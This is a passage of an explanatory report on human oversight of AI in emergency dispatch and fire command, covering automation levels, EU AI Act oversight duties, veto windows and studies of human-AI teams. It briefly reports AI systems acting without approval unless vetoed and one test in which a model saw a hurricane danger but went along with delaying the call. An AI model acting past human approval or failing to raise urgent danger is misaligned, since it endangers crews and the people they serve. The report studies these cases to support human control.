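If the AI has less authority, a person has to answer more questions, and in an emergency that person may be the busiest one on the team. It would be safer to make it impossible for the AI to exceed its authority. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose deciding before a mission which critical tasks require human approval and locking that setting, so that nobody can switch those tasks to automatic during the mission.

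### When the commander and the AI disagree

The level of automation largely determines whose decision stands when there is no time to talk. Up to level 5, nothing happens without the commander's approval. At level 6, the AI carries out its choice unless the commander vetoes it in time. From level 7 up, the commander can only try to reverse what the AI has already done, which may be impossible once a crew is inside a burning stairwell.

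Fire commanders want to keep the final say. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported on a panel of senior figures from British fire and rescue, who thought AI could speed up commanders' decisions but must not weaken their authority or their responsibility for the outcome. The panel asked for short messages tied to the decision at hand, because too much detail distracts commanders and their confusion spreads to crews. Neil Odin, a former chief fire officer, added that searching for complete certainty can be dangerous.

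The panel's most specific proposal on disagreement came from the head of operations at Design Confidence, a private company, who said the AI should support the commander and avoid confrontation unless a decision may breach safety protocols. This is one person's opinion, but the exception makes sense. For example, the AI could keep quiet if it would have parked an engine elsewhere, but object if a crew's air will run out before they can get back. The commander would still make the decision after an objection.

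Letting the machine override a person is sometimes justified. The US Air Force fits fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The National Academies report that it has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. The system has one clear goal and acts when the pilot has almost no time left. Few command decisions are like that. For example, a commander who sends the only ladder to one side of a building makes people on the other side wait.

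SAPEA advises against handing such moral trade-offs to AI at all. It argues that the values are hard to express formally, that AI cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them, and that it is doubtful that AI has a mandate to decide. It also advises against using AI where a decision depends on local knowledge that data do not capture, where a crisis has no precedent, and where the work is to build trust between people and organisations.

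SAPEA notes that human approval of an AI's advice means little if the person can't understand or question that advice. SAPEA also found no evidence yet on which level of control suits which task in crisis management, so the choice rests partly on judgement.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act limits that choice by placing strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that analyses a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. The Copenhagen tool would fit that description.

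Call transcription falls outside the high-risk group, even if the software picks out keywords, as long as it doesn't classify the call. A general flood or wildfire forecast is also outside the group, but a wildfire system that also recommends where to send staff is in it. The draft does not give an evacuation order as an example. An AI that only advises whether residents should leave may fall outside the dispatch category, but one that also directs crews to move them probably falls inside it.

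Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. SAPEA reads this as a ban on high-risk systems that run without human oversight. The article doesn't specify a level on the ten-level scale, but level 5 easily complies and level 10 clearly does not. Levels 6 and 7 might comply if someone is watching and can step in in time to affect the outcome.

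These duties do not apply yet. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will start on 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, instead of the original date of August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Triage software that counts as a medical device can also come under separate product rules, with a later date in 2028.

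A service could meet the legal duty and still be unprepared. Giving a dispatcher a stop button and a training certificate satisfies much of Article 14, but the dispatcher may not notice when the AI should be stopped.

### Choosing a level for three tasks

For each task, the service has to decide whether a person should approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Approval delays every case by d seconds. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the person catches a share c of those errors, and each error that gets through costs R seconds of lost time. On average, approval saves e × c × R seconds per case, so it is worth its delay when

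e × c × R > d

The figures below are invented, and a service would replace them with results from its own silent trial and exercises. The levels are a reasonable starting point.

| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call transcription | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Evacuation order | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

An AI that transcribes emergency calls should show the transcript on the main screen at once, without waiting for someone to check it, and keep the audio available. Suppose it gets an important word wrong in one call in ten, and the call-taker needs 5 seconds to ask the caller again. Checking the transcript first might take 20 seconds per call, and even perfect checking would save an average of only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 seconds. Translation needs more care, because a call-taker who doesn't speak the caller's language can't catch mistakes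 by listening.

Suppose an ambulance dispatch AI chooses wrongly in 5% of cases, each wrong choice adds a 6-minute delay, and human approval takes 15 seconds. If dispatchers catch a fraction c of the errors, approval saves an average of 0.05 × c × 360 = 18c seconds per case, so it saves more time than it takes only if they catch more than 83% of the errors. Dispatchers who overtrust the AI and approve almost everything will catch fewer than that, so their approval will add delay with little safety. The service can measure c by planting errors in exercises.

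The average also doesn't distinguish between sending an ambulance nobody needs, which can turn back, and failing to send one that is needed, which loses time that can't be recovered. The service should therefore begin at level 5 for every dispatch. If exercises show that dispatchers catch few errors when approving the AI's recommendations, and the city has ambulances to spare, the service could move to level 6 for sending the first ambulance to the most urgent calls. A dispatcher should still approve any decision to send nobody, lower a call's priority or divert an ambulance from another patient.

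Suppose an AI would give the wrong evacuation order in one case in ten, each wrong order wastes 10 minutes, and a commander takes 30 seconds to approve an order. Errors would then waste an average of 60 seconds per case, so requiring approval saves time overall if the commander catches more than half of them. In a flood with a day's warning, the 30 seconds hardly matter. Lost time is also a poor measure of the harm, because a wrong order can send residents into a smoke-filled stairwell, and the choice may put some people at risk to protect others.

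The AI can forecast the smoke or the water by itself and show two or three options with their likely consequences. The commander picks one, and the AI sends the message only after the commander approves it. Offering several options (level 3) is debatable at the choosing stage. One physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed found a "medium risk" label useless without a clear recommendation, and a commander with two minutes to decide may feel the same. In a fast fire, a single recommendation (level 4) is defensible. If the commander can't be reached, the authority to approve should pass to a deputy the service named before the incident.

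## Deciding when the AI should advise and when the human should step in

An AI at the right level of automation can still give advice at the wrong time. In the first minute of a fire, it has few sensor readings, so its forecast is often wrong. Five minutes later it has many more readings, but the commander may have already sent the crew in. Timing also matters when the commander oversees the AI, because an override helps only if it comes before the AI's action has caused harm.

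### How long to wait for a better answer

Suppose a commander has to choose a stairwell for an evacuation, and commanders without help choose well 55% of the time. The AI's advice becomes more accurate as readings come in, but the chance that the commander has already committed to a stairwell also grows. If the commander follows the advice whenever it comes in time, then

Expected gain = (AI's accuracy − 55%) × chance that the commander has not yet committed

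| Advice arrives after | AI's accuracy | Commander already committed | Expected gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 10% | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| 3 minutes | 75% | 30% | 20 × 0.7 = 14 |
| 6 minutes | 85% | 80% | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |

Three minutes is the best of these times. A service that judged the AI by accuracy alone would wait six minutes and lose more than half the benefit.

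These figures are invented. A service can measure the AI's accuracy at each minute in a silent trial and the commanders' decision times in exercises. It needs the full range of decision times, because an average can mislead. In Copenhagen, the warning came on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognized the arrest, but Blomberg and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.3 minutes for the warning and 1.5 minutes for the dispatcher's recognition, so a single call could differ greatly from the average.

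Commanders won't follow all the advice that reaches them in time. If they follow the same share of it whenever it arrives, each gain shrinks in proportion and three minutes is still best. But they may follow early advice more often. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) cites research showing that stress makes people more committed to their first choice. Mastrianni and colleagues likewise suggest that an earlier recommendation could stop a team from preparing a blood transfusion the patient doesn't need. Still, commanders would have to follow the one-minute advice more than three times as often as the three-minute advice for it to do more good (14 ÷ 4.5 = 3.1). The calculation also leaves out that late advice can reduce trust in later incidents, which is another reason not to wait six minutes.

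### Reversible decisions and provisional answers

Waiting is less costly when the commander can still change course. An engine on the wrong side of the building can move, but residents halfway down a smoky stairwell can't easily turn back. Let r be the chance that a commander who has already committed can still switch to the AI's plan without loss. The gain is then

(AI's accuracy − 55%) × (chance of not having committed + r × chance of having committed)

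If r is 0.5, the gains are 4.75, 17 and 18 points, so six minutes is now slightly better than three. The two are equal when r is about 0.44. Most reversals lose some of the benefit because crews have to hear the new order and move again, so a service should count only what is left.

The AI could also give a provisional answer after one minute and update it after three and six. Of every 100 commanders, 10 would commit before any advice came, 20 would use the one-minute answer, 50 the three-minute answer and 20 the six-minute answer. The average gain is

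0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 17 points

This 17-point gain is 3 points more than a single answer at three minutes would bring, but only if none of the undecided commanders act on the first answer at once. If a share q of them do, the gain falls to 17 − 12.5q points, which is less than the single answer's 14 once q exceeds 24%.

Starting the updates at three minutes is safer. The gain is 16 points if commanders keep to their usual timing, and 14 if all undecided commanders act on the three-minute answer immediately. An early answer that is barely better than the commander's own judgement is hardly worth showing.

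### Advice at once, on request or after a first answer

A service can also choose whether staff see the AI's answer before forming their own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared these options in three preregistered experiments. People living in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. They knew the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they never learned whether their answers were correct.

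In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of photographs. For half the pairs, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so for 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same under both methods. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if its answer was shown automatically. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask for it, though that difference could be due to chance. People were more likely to follow advice they had asked for, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

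In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. For half the pairs they also saw a score for how similar the faces were, and for the rest they had to request it. They requested it for 12.6% of those pairs, and overall accuracy was again about the same. Kokje and colleagues conclude that the scores did harm, partly because people were less accurate when they asked for one. But people probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, and might have done badly on those anyway.

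The third experiment tested advice after a first answer. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without the AI and 40 with its answer in view. For another 40 they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their mind. Both kinds of help improved accuracy. The errors break down as follows:

| Share of all decisions | AI's answer always in view | AI's answer only after a disagreement |
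|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Accuracy was 92.3% when the AI's answer was always in view and 93.2% when it appeared only after a disagreement, a difference that could be due to chance. People who answered first made better use of the advice they saw. But when they made the same mistake as the AI, the screen showed nothing to prompt them to reconsider. Overall, their final answer matched the AI's wrong answer in 2.82% of decisions, compared with 2.12% when the AI's answer was always in view.

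Kokje and colleagues report that, if the analysis leaves out these silent cases, people who answer first do better on the cases the AI gets wrong. This comparison is unfair because it removes people's own mistakes from one condition but not the other.

The figures also give the two rates of appropriate reliance. When participants answered first, they switched to correct advice in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer in 84% of those where it was wrong. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues kept their correct answers about as often but switched to correct advice far less often. If experienced dispatchers behave like them, advice given after they have made their own judgement will correct few of their mistakes.

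### What the extra step costs

Kokje and colleagues compared accuracy and agreement, not speed. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both accuracy and time. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for an imaginary sick alien from a list of rules. About half of them worked against an on-screen countdown that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. These are the results with the countdown:

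| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed second-best or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI's answer first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer made people follow poor advice less often, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Without the countdown, answering first took only about 3 seconds longer (79 versus 76), because people who saw the AI's answer first did not rush.

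In 20 minutes, a person who takes 41 seconds per puzzle finishes about 29, and a person who takes 55 seconds finishes about 22. Multiplying these totals by accuracy, which gives half marks for a second-best medicine, yields roughly 22 and 17 points. If emergency calls are queued, asking dispatchers to answer first could therefore help fewer callers, even if each decision is slightly better.

Some people may still need to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed poor advice. Among those who followed it most often, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other participants were about as accurate on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer first, and they were faster. This is only tentative evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and the puzzles put all the facts on the screen. But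 participants' tendency to follow poor advice was fairly stable through the session, which suggests that an emergency service could use its logs to decide who should answer first, and have them do so only for hard decisions.

A dispatch system can avoid most of the delay by treating what the dispatcher has already entered as the first answer and showing the AI's answer only if it differs. In the face-matching experiment, this method would have interrupted people in about 15% of decisions. It doesn't catch cases where the dispatcher and the AI make the same mistake, so a supervisor should review a sample of the cases where they agreed.

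### When the AI should interrupt

Many people prefer an AI that waits for a question. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that one participant found an AI's unprompted ideas "patronising", and that people felt less anxious and more in control once the AI was changed to respond only on request. But people in a brainstorm know when they are stuck, whereas a commander who doesn't know that smoke is rising in the second stairwell has no reason to ask about it. The AI can wait to be asked about building layouts and hydrant locations, but it has to warn of immediate danger unprompted.

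An unrequested warning is worth giving if its expected benefit outweighs the disruption it causes. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that the disruption is greater in a group because everyone's attention turns to the message. A spoken warning on a shared radio channel could hold up every crew at a fire. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach for human teams, with a threshold for stepping in that allows for the chance that people will ignore the advice. The paper warns that needless interventions could harm the team's performance and reduce trust in the coach.

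Systems built on language models may also misjudge how much time is left. *GPTNT* (2026) tested AI agents on a video game in which two players must defuse a bomb before a countdown ends. The agents often misread the clock, and those that noted how little time remained didn't noticeably change their behavior. Some newer models do better. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) found that some leading models matched human performance in a cooperative card game where players could communicate only through the timing of their moves. However, only models that received the game as text, rather than playing in real time, were as efficient as people. It is safer to let ordinary software keep the time and trigger the warning.

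An AI can also recognise a danger but fail to push for action. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) placed models in crews facing situations drawn from accident reports. On a ship sailing towards hurricane-force winds, Qwen 3.7 Max gave reasons to call the captain but never offered to make the call. It then agreed with the others to wait for the 5 a.m. weather routing package, by which time the ship would already be in those winds. Claude Fable 5.1 passed a case in which it played the flight engineer on an airliner running low on fuel while the captain dealt with the landing gear. A service should test its own AI in the same way, with a commander who is busy and reluctant to listen.

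### Catching an error before the veto window closes

At level 6 of the automation scale, the AI acts unless a person stops it within the veto window. An error gets stopped only if the person checks the action, recognises that it is wrong and finishes the veto in time:

Chance of stopping an error = chance of checking × chance of recognising it × chance of finishing in time

Suppose the AI has picked the wrong engines and will send them in 15 seconds unless the dispatcher intervenes. Suppose also that the dispatcher checks 60% of such actions, recognises 80% of the errors among them, and stops 70% of those in time. The chance of stopping an error is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about two in three errors go through even though the dispatcher has the formal power to stop them all.

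Very high and very low trust can both make this worse. A dispatcher who trusts the AI a great deal seldom checks its actions, while one who distrusts it checks almost all of them, including the correct ones, so closely that time often runs out. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Trust in the AI | Checks | Recognises the error | Finishes within 15 seconds | Errors stopped in 15 seconds | Errors stopped in 30 seconds |
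|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 80% | 80% | 19% | 22% |
| Moderate | 60% | 80% | 70% | 34% | 43% |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 35% | 27% | 61% |

The last column is for a 30-second window, with the chance of finishing in time assumed to rise to 90% for high and moderate trust and to 80% for low trust. The longer window helps dispatchers with low trust a great deal but barely helps those with high trust. More time won't help if staff let errors through because they don't check for them.

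A longer window also delays every correct action, unless staff can release the action early. In the previous section's ambulance example, 5% of the AI's choices were wrong, and each wrong choice added 6 minutes. Stopping 34% of these errors would save an average of about 6 seconds per dispatch (0.05 × 0.34 × 360), while the window would add 15 seconds. A service that moves its first ambulance to level 6 should therefore keep the window to a few seconds and let staff continue checking afterwards, since an ambulance can turn back. Longer windows make more sense for actions that are hard to undo but can't wait indefinitely for a reply, such as cutting off the gas to a burning building.

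### How long people take to step in

No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a veto window in dispatch or fire command. Related studies suggest that people respond much faster to a message on the screen than to an error they must notice themselves. In a ship-mooring experiment, *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* recorded an average response time of 4.8 seconds when two operators received 16 recommendations. In a simulated air separation plant, *Shadow operator* (2023) had the automation make wrong decisions, and two operators took at least 114 seconds to take control. The tasks differ and each study had only two operators, but a 15-second window that is long enough to answer a message could be too short to notice an error.

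People are also slower to step in when the automation usually acts by itself. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half it moved the aircraft apart by itself. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose software moved the aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to deal with the missed conflicts, though they caught about as many.

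The results on trust complicate the table above. When students trusted the software more than they usually did, they caught more of the conflicts it missed. Each extra point of trust on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of catching one by 1.36. Perhaps students who felt in control of the task trusted the software more and watched for conflicts more carefully. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce the finding from their earlier experiment that higher trust slowed people down. Each extra point of workload, relative to the student's own average, divided the odds of catching a conflict by 1.75, although the earlier experiment had found no effect of workload.

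*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people stop checking. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated drones that labelled soldiers as friendly, neutral or enemy, with about 92% of labels correct. In one mission, participants had to confirm each label. In another, the labels took effect at once and participants could correct them afterwards, which the researchers call "veto" although there was no countdown. Participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected in the "veto" mission. They could correct a label at any point in the five-minute mission, so a short deadline for each label can't explain this.

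Dropping the confirmation step also brought little benefit. The share of correctly identified targets was 88.5% without it and 89.1% with it, and workload scores were 52.6 without it and 54.0 with it. Neither difference was reliable. The analysis excluded six people with unusual trust ratings or behaviour, who may have been the most likely to check everything or nothing.

### Making it possible to step in

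A service should measure whether its staff can override the AI in time. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a way to do this for AI that defends computer networks. They use logs and tests of the override controls to estimate the chance that a qualified person can override an action within a set time limit. In their example, 95% of overrides must come within the limit to pass. This is stricter than requiring only the average to fall within it. If overrides take 10 seconds on average but one in five takes 20, the system fails with a 15-second limit. They applied the method only to two invented scenarios, and a control room would still need exercises with planted errors.

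Controls can discourage people from stepping in. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people tend to avoid an emergency stop if restarting the system is slow and costly. The paper proposes a button that pauses the automation for a preset time, after which the automation resumes by itself. In dispatch, this would let a dispatcher who doubts the AI hold the fire engines for another 20 seconds before deciding whether it is wrong. If the action can't be undone, the system should request approval after the pause instead of resuming by itself.

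The AI can also start with a cautious action that gives the human time to step in. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for ships that proposes a single careful manoeuvre while a human operator gets ready to take over. For the apartment fire, the AI could send the nearest engine at once and hold the other three for the dispatcher's approval.

Neerincx and colleagues recommend planning before an incident when people will supervise, intervene or take over, especially for decisions with serious or ethical consequences. They also suggest rehearsing "plays", prepared patterns of teamwork like those in sport. For example, a fire service could agree that the AI gives its first smoke forecast at three minutes, the commander then confirms or changes the evacuation route, and a deputy watches the AI's actions while the commander is on the radio. They based this advice on earlier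 research and two expert workshops, and did not test whether it helps teams do better.

### Signs of bad timing in an incident log

The log described earlier records when advice arrived. To help diagnose timing problems, it must also record when the AI produced its answer, when the person opened it, when the person committed to a plan, and when any override took effect.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to try |
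|---|---|---|
| Correct advice often arrives just after the decision | The AI waits too long for a more accurate answer | Show an earlier answer and update it |
| Commanders act on answers that the AI soon changes | The first answer comes too early | Hold it back until it clearly beats unaided judgement |
| Staff close advice within a second or two | It interrupts them or repeats what they know | Show it only when it differs from their plan |
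| Vetoes come in the last seconds or just after the window closes | The window is too short, or the alert is easy to miss | Add a pause button or a clearer alert |
| Wrong actions go through and nobody opened them | Staff trust the AI too much or are too busy | Require approval and compare quiet shifts with busy ones |

The last pattern, in which staff review few of the AI's actions, needs the most care because either overtrust or overload can cause it. If staff review few actions even on quiet nights, they probably trust the AI too much, and showing them its errors may help. If they stop checking only when calls pile up, they need fewer actions to check or a second person to check them.

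## Testing human-AI teams in simulated emergencies

Most experiments described so far paired one person with an AI. In a control room, a dispatcher, a supervisor and an incident commander may all see the same recommendation and trust it to different degrees, and each also sees how the others react. In a simulated emergency, researchers can study such a team without endangering anyone, and they can decide beforehand when the AI will be wrong.

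### When several people share one AI

In a team of three people and one AI, each person has some level of trust in the AI and in each of the other two people, which makes at least nine trust relationships. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, add trust in pairs of members and in the team as a whole. When they searched for research on trust at team level, only four of 186 articles qualified. Two of those were experiments, and both measured the trust of a single human member.

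One person's distrust of an AI might spread to colleagues. If an experienced dispatcher says over the radio that the AI's smoke forecasts are useless, a commander who has never used them may stop reading them. Ulfert and colleagues raise this possibility using the example of a nurse whose doubts about an AI affect a doctor, but they leave it as an open question. Spreading the distrust would help if the dispatcher had seen many bad forecasts, but would do harm if the dispatcher was reacting to a single unlucky error.

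NeoCITIES is a simulation in which a team allocates scarce emergency resources under time pressure. *Let's Think Together!* used it to compare three-member teams with no, one or two AI members. People trusted AI teammates less than human ones and felt there was less shared understanding in teams that included AI. Talking about actions and stating goals explicitly helped the mixed teams in particular. The lower trust in AI may have been justified or too low, depending on how well the AI performed. Only the teams with one AI member allow a test of how people affect each other's trust in the AI, because teams with two AI members have only one person.

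An AI's behaviour can also affect how much its human teammates trust each other. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, put 38 students in pairs and gave each pair a pre-programmed agent, which they presented as an AI. In eight six-minute rounds, a pair placed 12 crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver and the agent placed 12 more, which the students could move. Each student saw only some types of crime, so the two had to share what they knew.

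In some rounds the agent explained its placements and showed how certain it was, and in others it did neither. The researchers also varied the agent's reliability, making it highly certain of nine of its 12 placements in the reliable rounds and three in the unreliable ones. The table gives the estimated effects of withholding the explanations and certainty levels and of making the agent less reliable.

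| Measure | Agent less reliable | Agent gave no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent (questionnaire points) | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Trust in the human teammate (questionnaire points) | −0.04, could be chance | −0.13 |
| Agent's placements left in place, out of 12 | −0.32, could be chance | −0.34, could be chance |
| Seconds before moving a placement | +14 | −4, could be chance |

Without explanations, the students trusted each other slightly less and rated their teamwork lower. Perhaps the explanations had given them something to discuss. Lower reliability did not measurably affect their trust in each other.

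Lower reliability clearly reduced trust in the agent, but its effect on acceptance is uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 fewer accepted placements per round to 0.1 more, so a small fall is quite possible. The response times cover only the placements that a student moved, so they show that people took longer to reject advice from a less reliable agent. A dispatcher who needed 14 more seconds to reject a wrong dispatch would use nearly all of a 15-second veto window. However, planning crime prevention is calmer than responding to an emergency, and an agent that is less certain than usual differs from one that fails outright.

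### Six AI advisers in a collapsed building

A much larger experiment came from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the video game Minecraft, 113 teams of three searched a partly collapsed building for victims. The medic identified and treated injuries, the engineer cleared rubble and knew which rooms might collapse, and the transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room. Treating a critically injured victim required the medic and one other player. Each team completed two 17-minute missions and lost its shared map for part of the second.

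*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight conditions. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and each of six AI advisers worked with a different set of 14 teams. The AI advisers could follow what the players did and saw, but did not know where undiscovered victims were. They were meant to improve teamwork and could not rescue victims themselves. Separate research groups had built them by 2022, using methods such as Bayesian models and neural networks to estimate what each player knew and intended. Newer models have not been tested in this experiment, although researchers still analyse its recordings. *TRIBE* (2026), for example, predicts team performance from the players' conversations.

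Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisers' 2,067 messages by purpose in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*. They count 232 missions, but 84 teams with an AI would have completed only 168 at two missions each, so the average was between about 9 and 12 messages per mission. Some messages gave the score or the time left. Others told a player to ask for help with a critical victim, or suggested removing out-of-date markers from the map. The most common motivational message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork". Some advisers sent many motivational messages, while others sent none.

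*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes an adviser that could name a player who had met none of a teammate's requests, once there were at least two. It could also ask the team to help a player with five unmet requests, or ask what was wrong if the team stood idle. It sent each kind of message at most once per mission so that the researchers could compare behaviour before and after it.

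That comparison is the best available evidence on whether teams complied. After the message about ignored requests, players ignored fewer requests in 12 of 18 missions. After the appeal to help a player with many unmet requests, the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. Neither result is strong evidence of a message's effect. If rises and falls were equally likely, 12 or more falls in 18 missions would happen about 12% of the time. The adviser also spoke when behaviour was unusually bad, and such behaviour often improves anyway. Unmet requests, by contrast, may accumulate as a mission goes on. Withholding the messages in randomly chosen missions, as the Copenhagen trial did with its warnings, would have separated their effects from these trends.

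Having an adviser made little difference to the average score. Pynadath and colleagues report that even teams with a human adviser did not score significantly higher than teams with none. The 13 teams with their own AI had the lowest scores, but these teams had also done worse in tests of gaming skill, and their AI spoke less than any other adviser.

The average may combine opposite effects. In a 2024 analysis, Bendell and colleagues sorted teams by task skill (such as gaming experience and sense of direction) and aptitude for teamwork (such as reading emotions), then compared the 53 teams that were low on both (weak) or high on both (strong). AI advice raised the weak teams' scores about as much as human advice did, and may have lowered the strong teams' scores. A difference this large between the two kinds of team would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

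That pattern is plausible, but the sample was small. The comparison included only about half of all teams, so the groups without an AI probably had three or four teams each, and one unusual team could shift a group's average. The analysis also pooled six very different AI advisers and used only the second mission.

The content of the messages may matter too. In their 2023 paper, Bendell and colleagues found that teams tended to score lower when a larger share of one adviser's messages was motivational (a correlation of −0.56). With the adviser that Pynadath and colleagues built, teams that received a larger share of motivational messages tended to rescue fewer critically injured victims (−0.61). Each correlation rests on about 14 teams and is one of many that the researchers tested. An AI may also send more encouragement to teams that are already struggling. Because Pynadath's adviser congratulated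 a team at most once per mission, a larger share of motivational messages probably just meant that it sent fewer messages of other kinds.

If advice mainly helps struggling teams, the AI has to recognise them early. In *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) sorted 222 mission transcripts into eight groups by the words players used, and three of these groups had markedly low scores. Their method picked the right group 47% of the time from the first tenth of a transcript and 76% of the time from the first third. They propose that an AI check a team after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of a mission, and step in only if the team is in a weak group and not improving. They have not tested this schedule on live teams. Two of the three weak groups consisted mostly of first missions, so the method may partly be detecting inexperience.

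*Socratic*, the paper on the AI coach described earlier, by contrast sets the penalty for interrupting to zero in its simulated flood rescue, on the grounds that a small delay is justified if it helps the rescue. That penalty seems too low if advice can make strong teams worse.

A later experiment in the same programme asked people how much they trusted the adviser. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,095 simulated bomb-disposal missions by 276 people, who worked in threes with one of two newer AI advisers. A team's score explained roughly 30 to 40% of the variation in how members rated their own team, but only about 1% of the variation in how trustworthy they found the AI. Teams may have been right not to credit or blame the adviser, since it was only one influence on the result. Even so, an emergency service cannot take a good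 exercise result as evidence that a team trusts its AI. The missions also provide less evidence than 1,095 independent ones would, because the same people played repeatedly, one of them 131 times.

### Twelve specialists and a chatbot

The Minecraft players were mostly young people without rescue training. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) instead tested twelve specialists in childhood diabetes with an average of ten years' experience. Each led a team through a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up dangerously in the blood. A chatbot based on GPT-4, with the latest treatment guidelines and a calculator, was available throughout.

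The specialists rated the chatbot on a scale from −3 to +3. It scored +1.4 for novelty, but −1.1 for dependability, −1.2 for efficiency and about −1.1 for clarity. Its answers were long and barely tailored to the patient. Someone also had to type in precise, timed measurements, then filter and check its answers, when the team was busiest. The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines, but could not distinguish a real abnormal potassium reading from one caused by a damaged blood sample.

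These specialists probably needed the chatbot least, since all of them had worked on the Italian guidelines for this condition. A junior doctor alone at night might have rated it differently. Monzani and colleagues conclude that AI increased the mental load and is not ready to lead such a case. However, their evidence on mental load comes from observation and interviews, and the chatbot never led a team. They did not report treatment times or errors and had no comparison group without the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot would help or harm patients.

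The complaints about typing and long answers are as much about the system's design as about the model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model connected directly to the patient monitor would avoid some of these problems. None of the team experiments in this section used a newer language model. The 2026 test described earlier, in which a ship sailed towards hurricane-force winds, put newer models in simulated crews, but it assessed the models' behaviour rather than people's trust in them.

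### When a person and an AI must act together

Consulting a chatbot is optional, but some tasks require a person and a machine to work together. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this requirement affects how people's trust changes after an error. Eighty people, mostly young adults, each searched a simulated disaster area with RescueBot, a program that followed fixed rules. RescueBot warned them about approaching rain three times. The first and third warnings were right, but the second predicted light rain when heavy rain was coming, and RescueBot apologised afterwards.

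Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each warning. The four groups, of 20 people each, differed in how the work was divided. The last column shows how closely trust followed the share of warnings that had been right so far (100%, 50% and 67%).

| Division of work | After first warning (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
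| Either could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each had separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Working together was optional but faster | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
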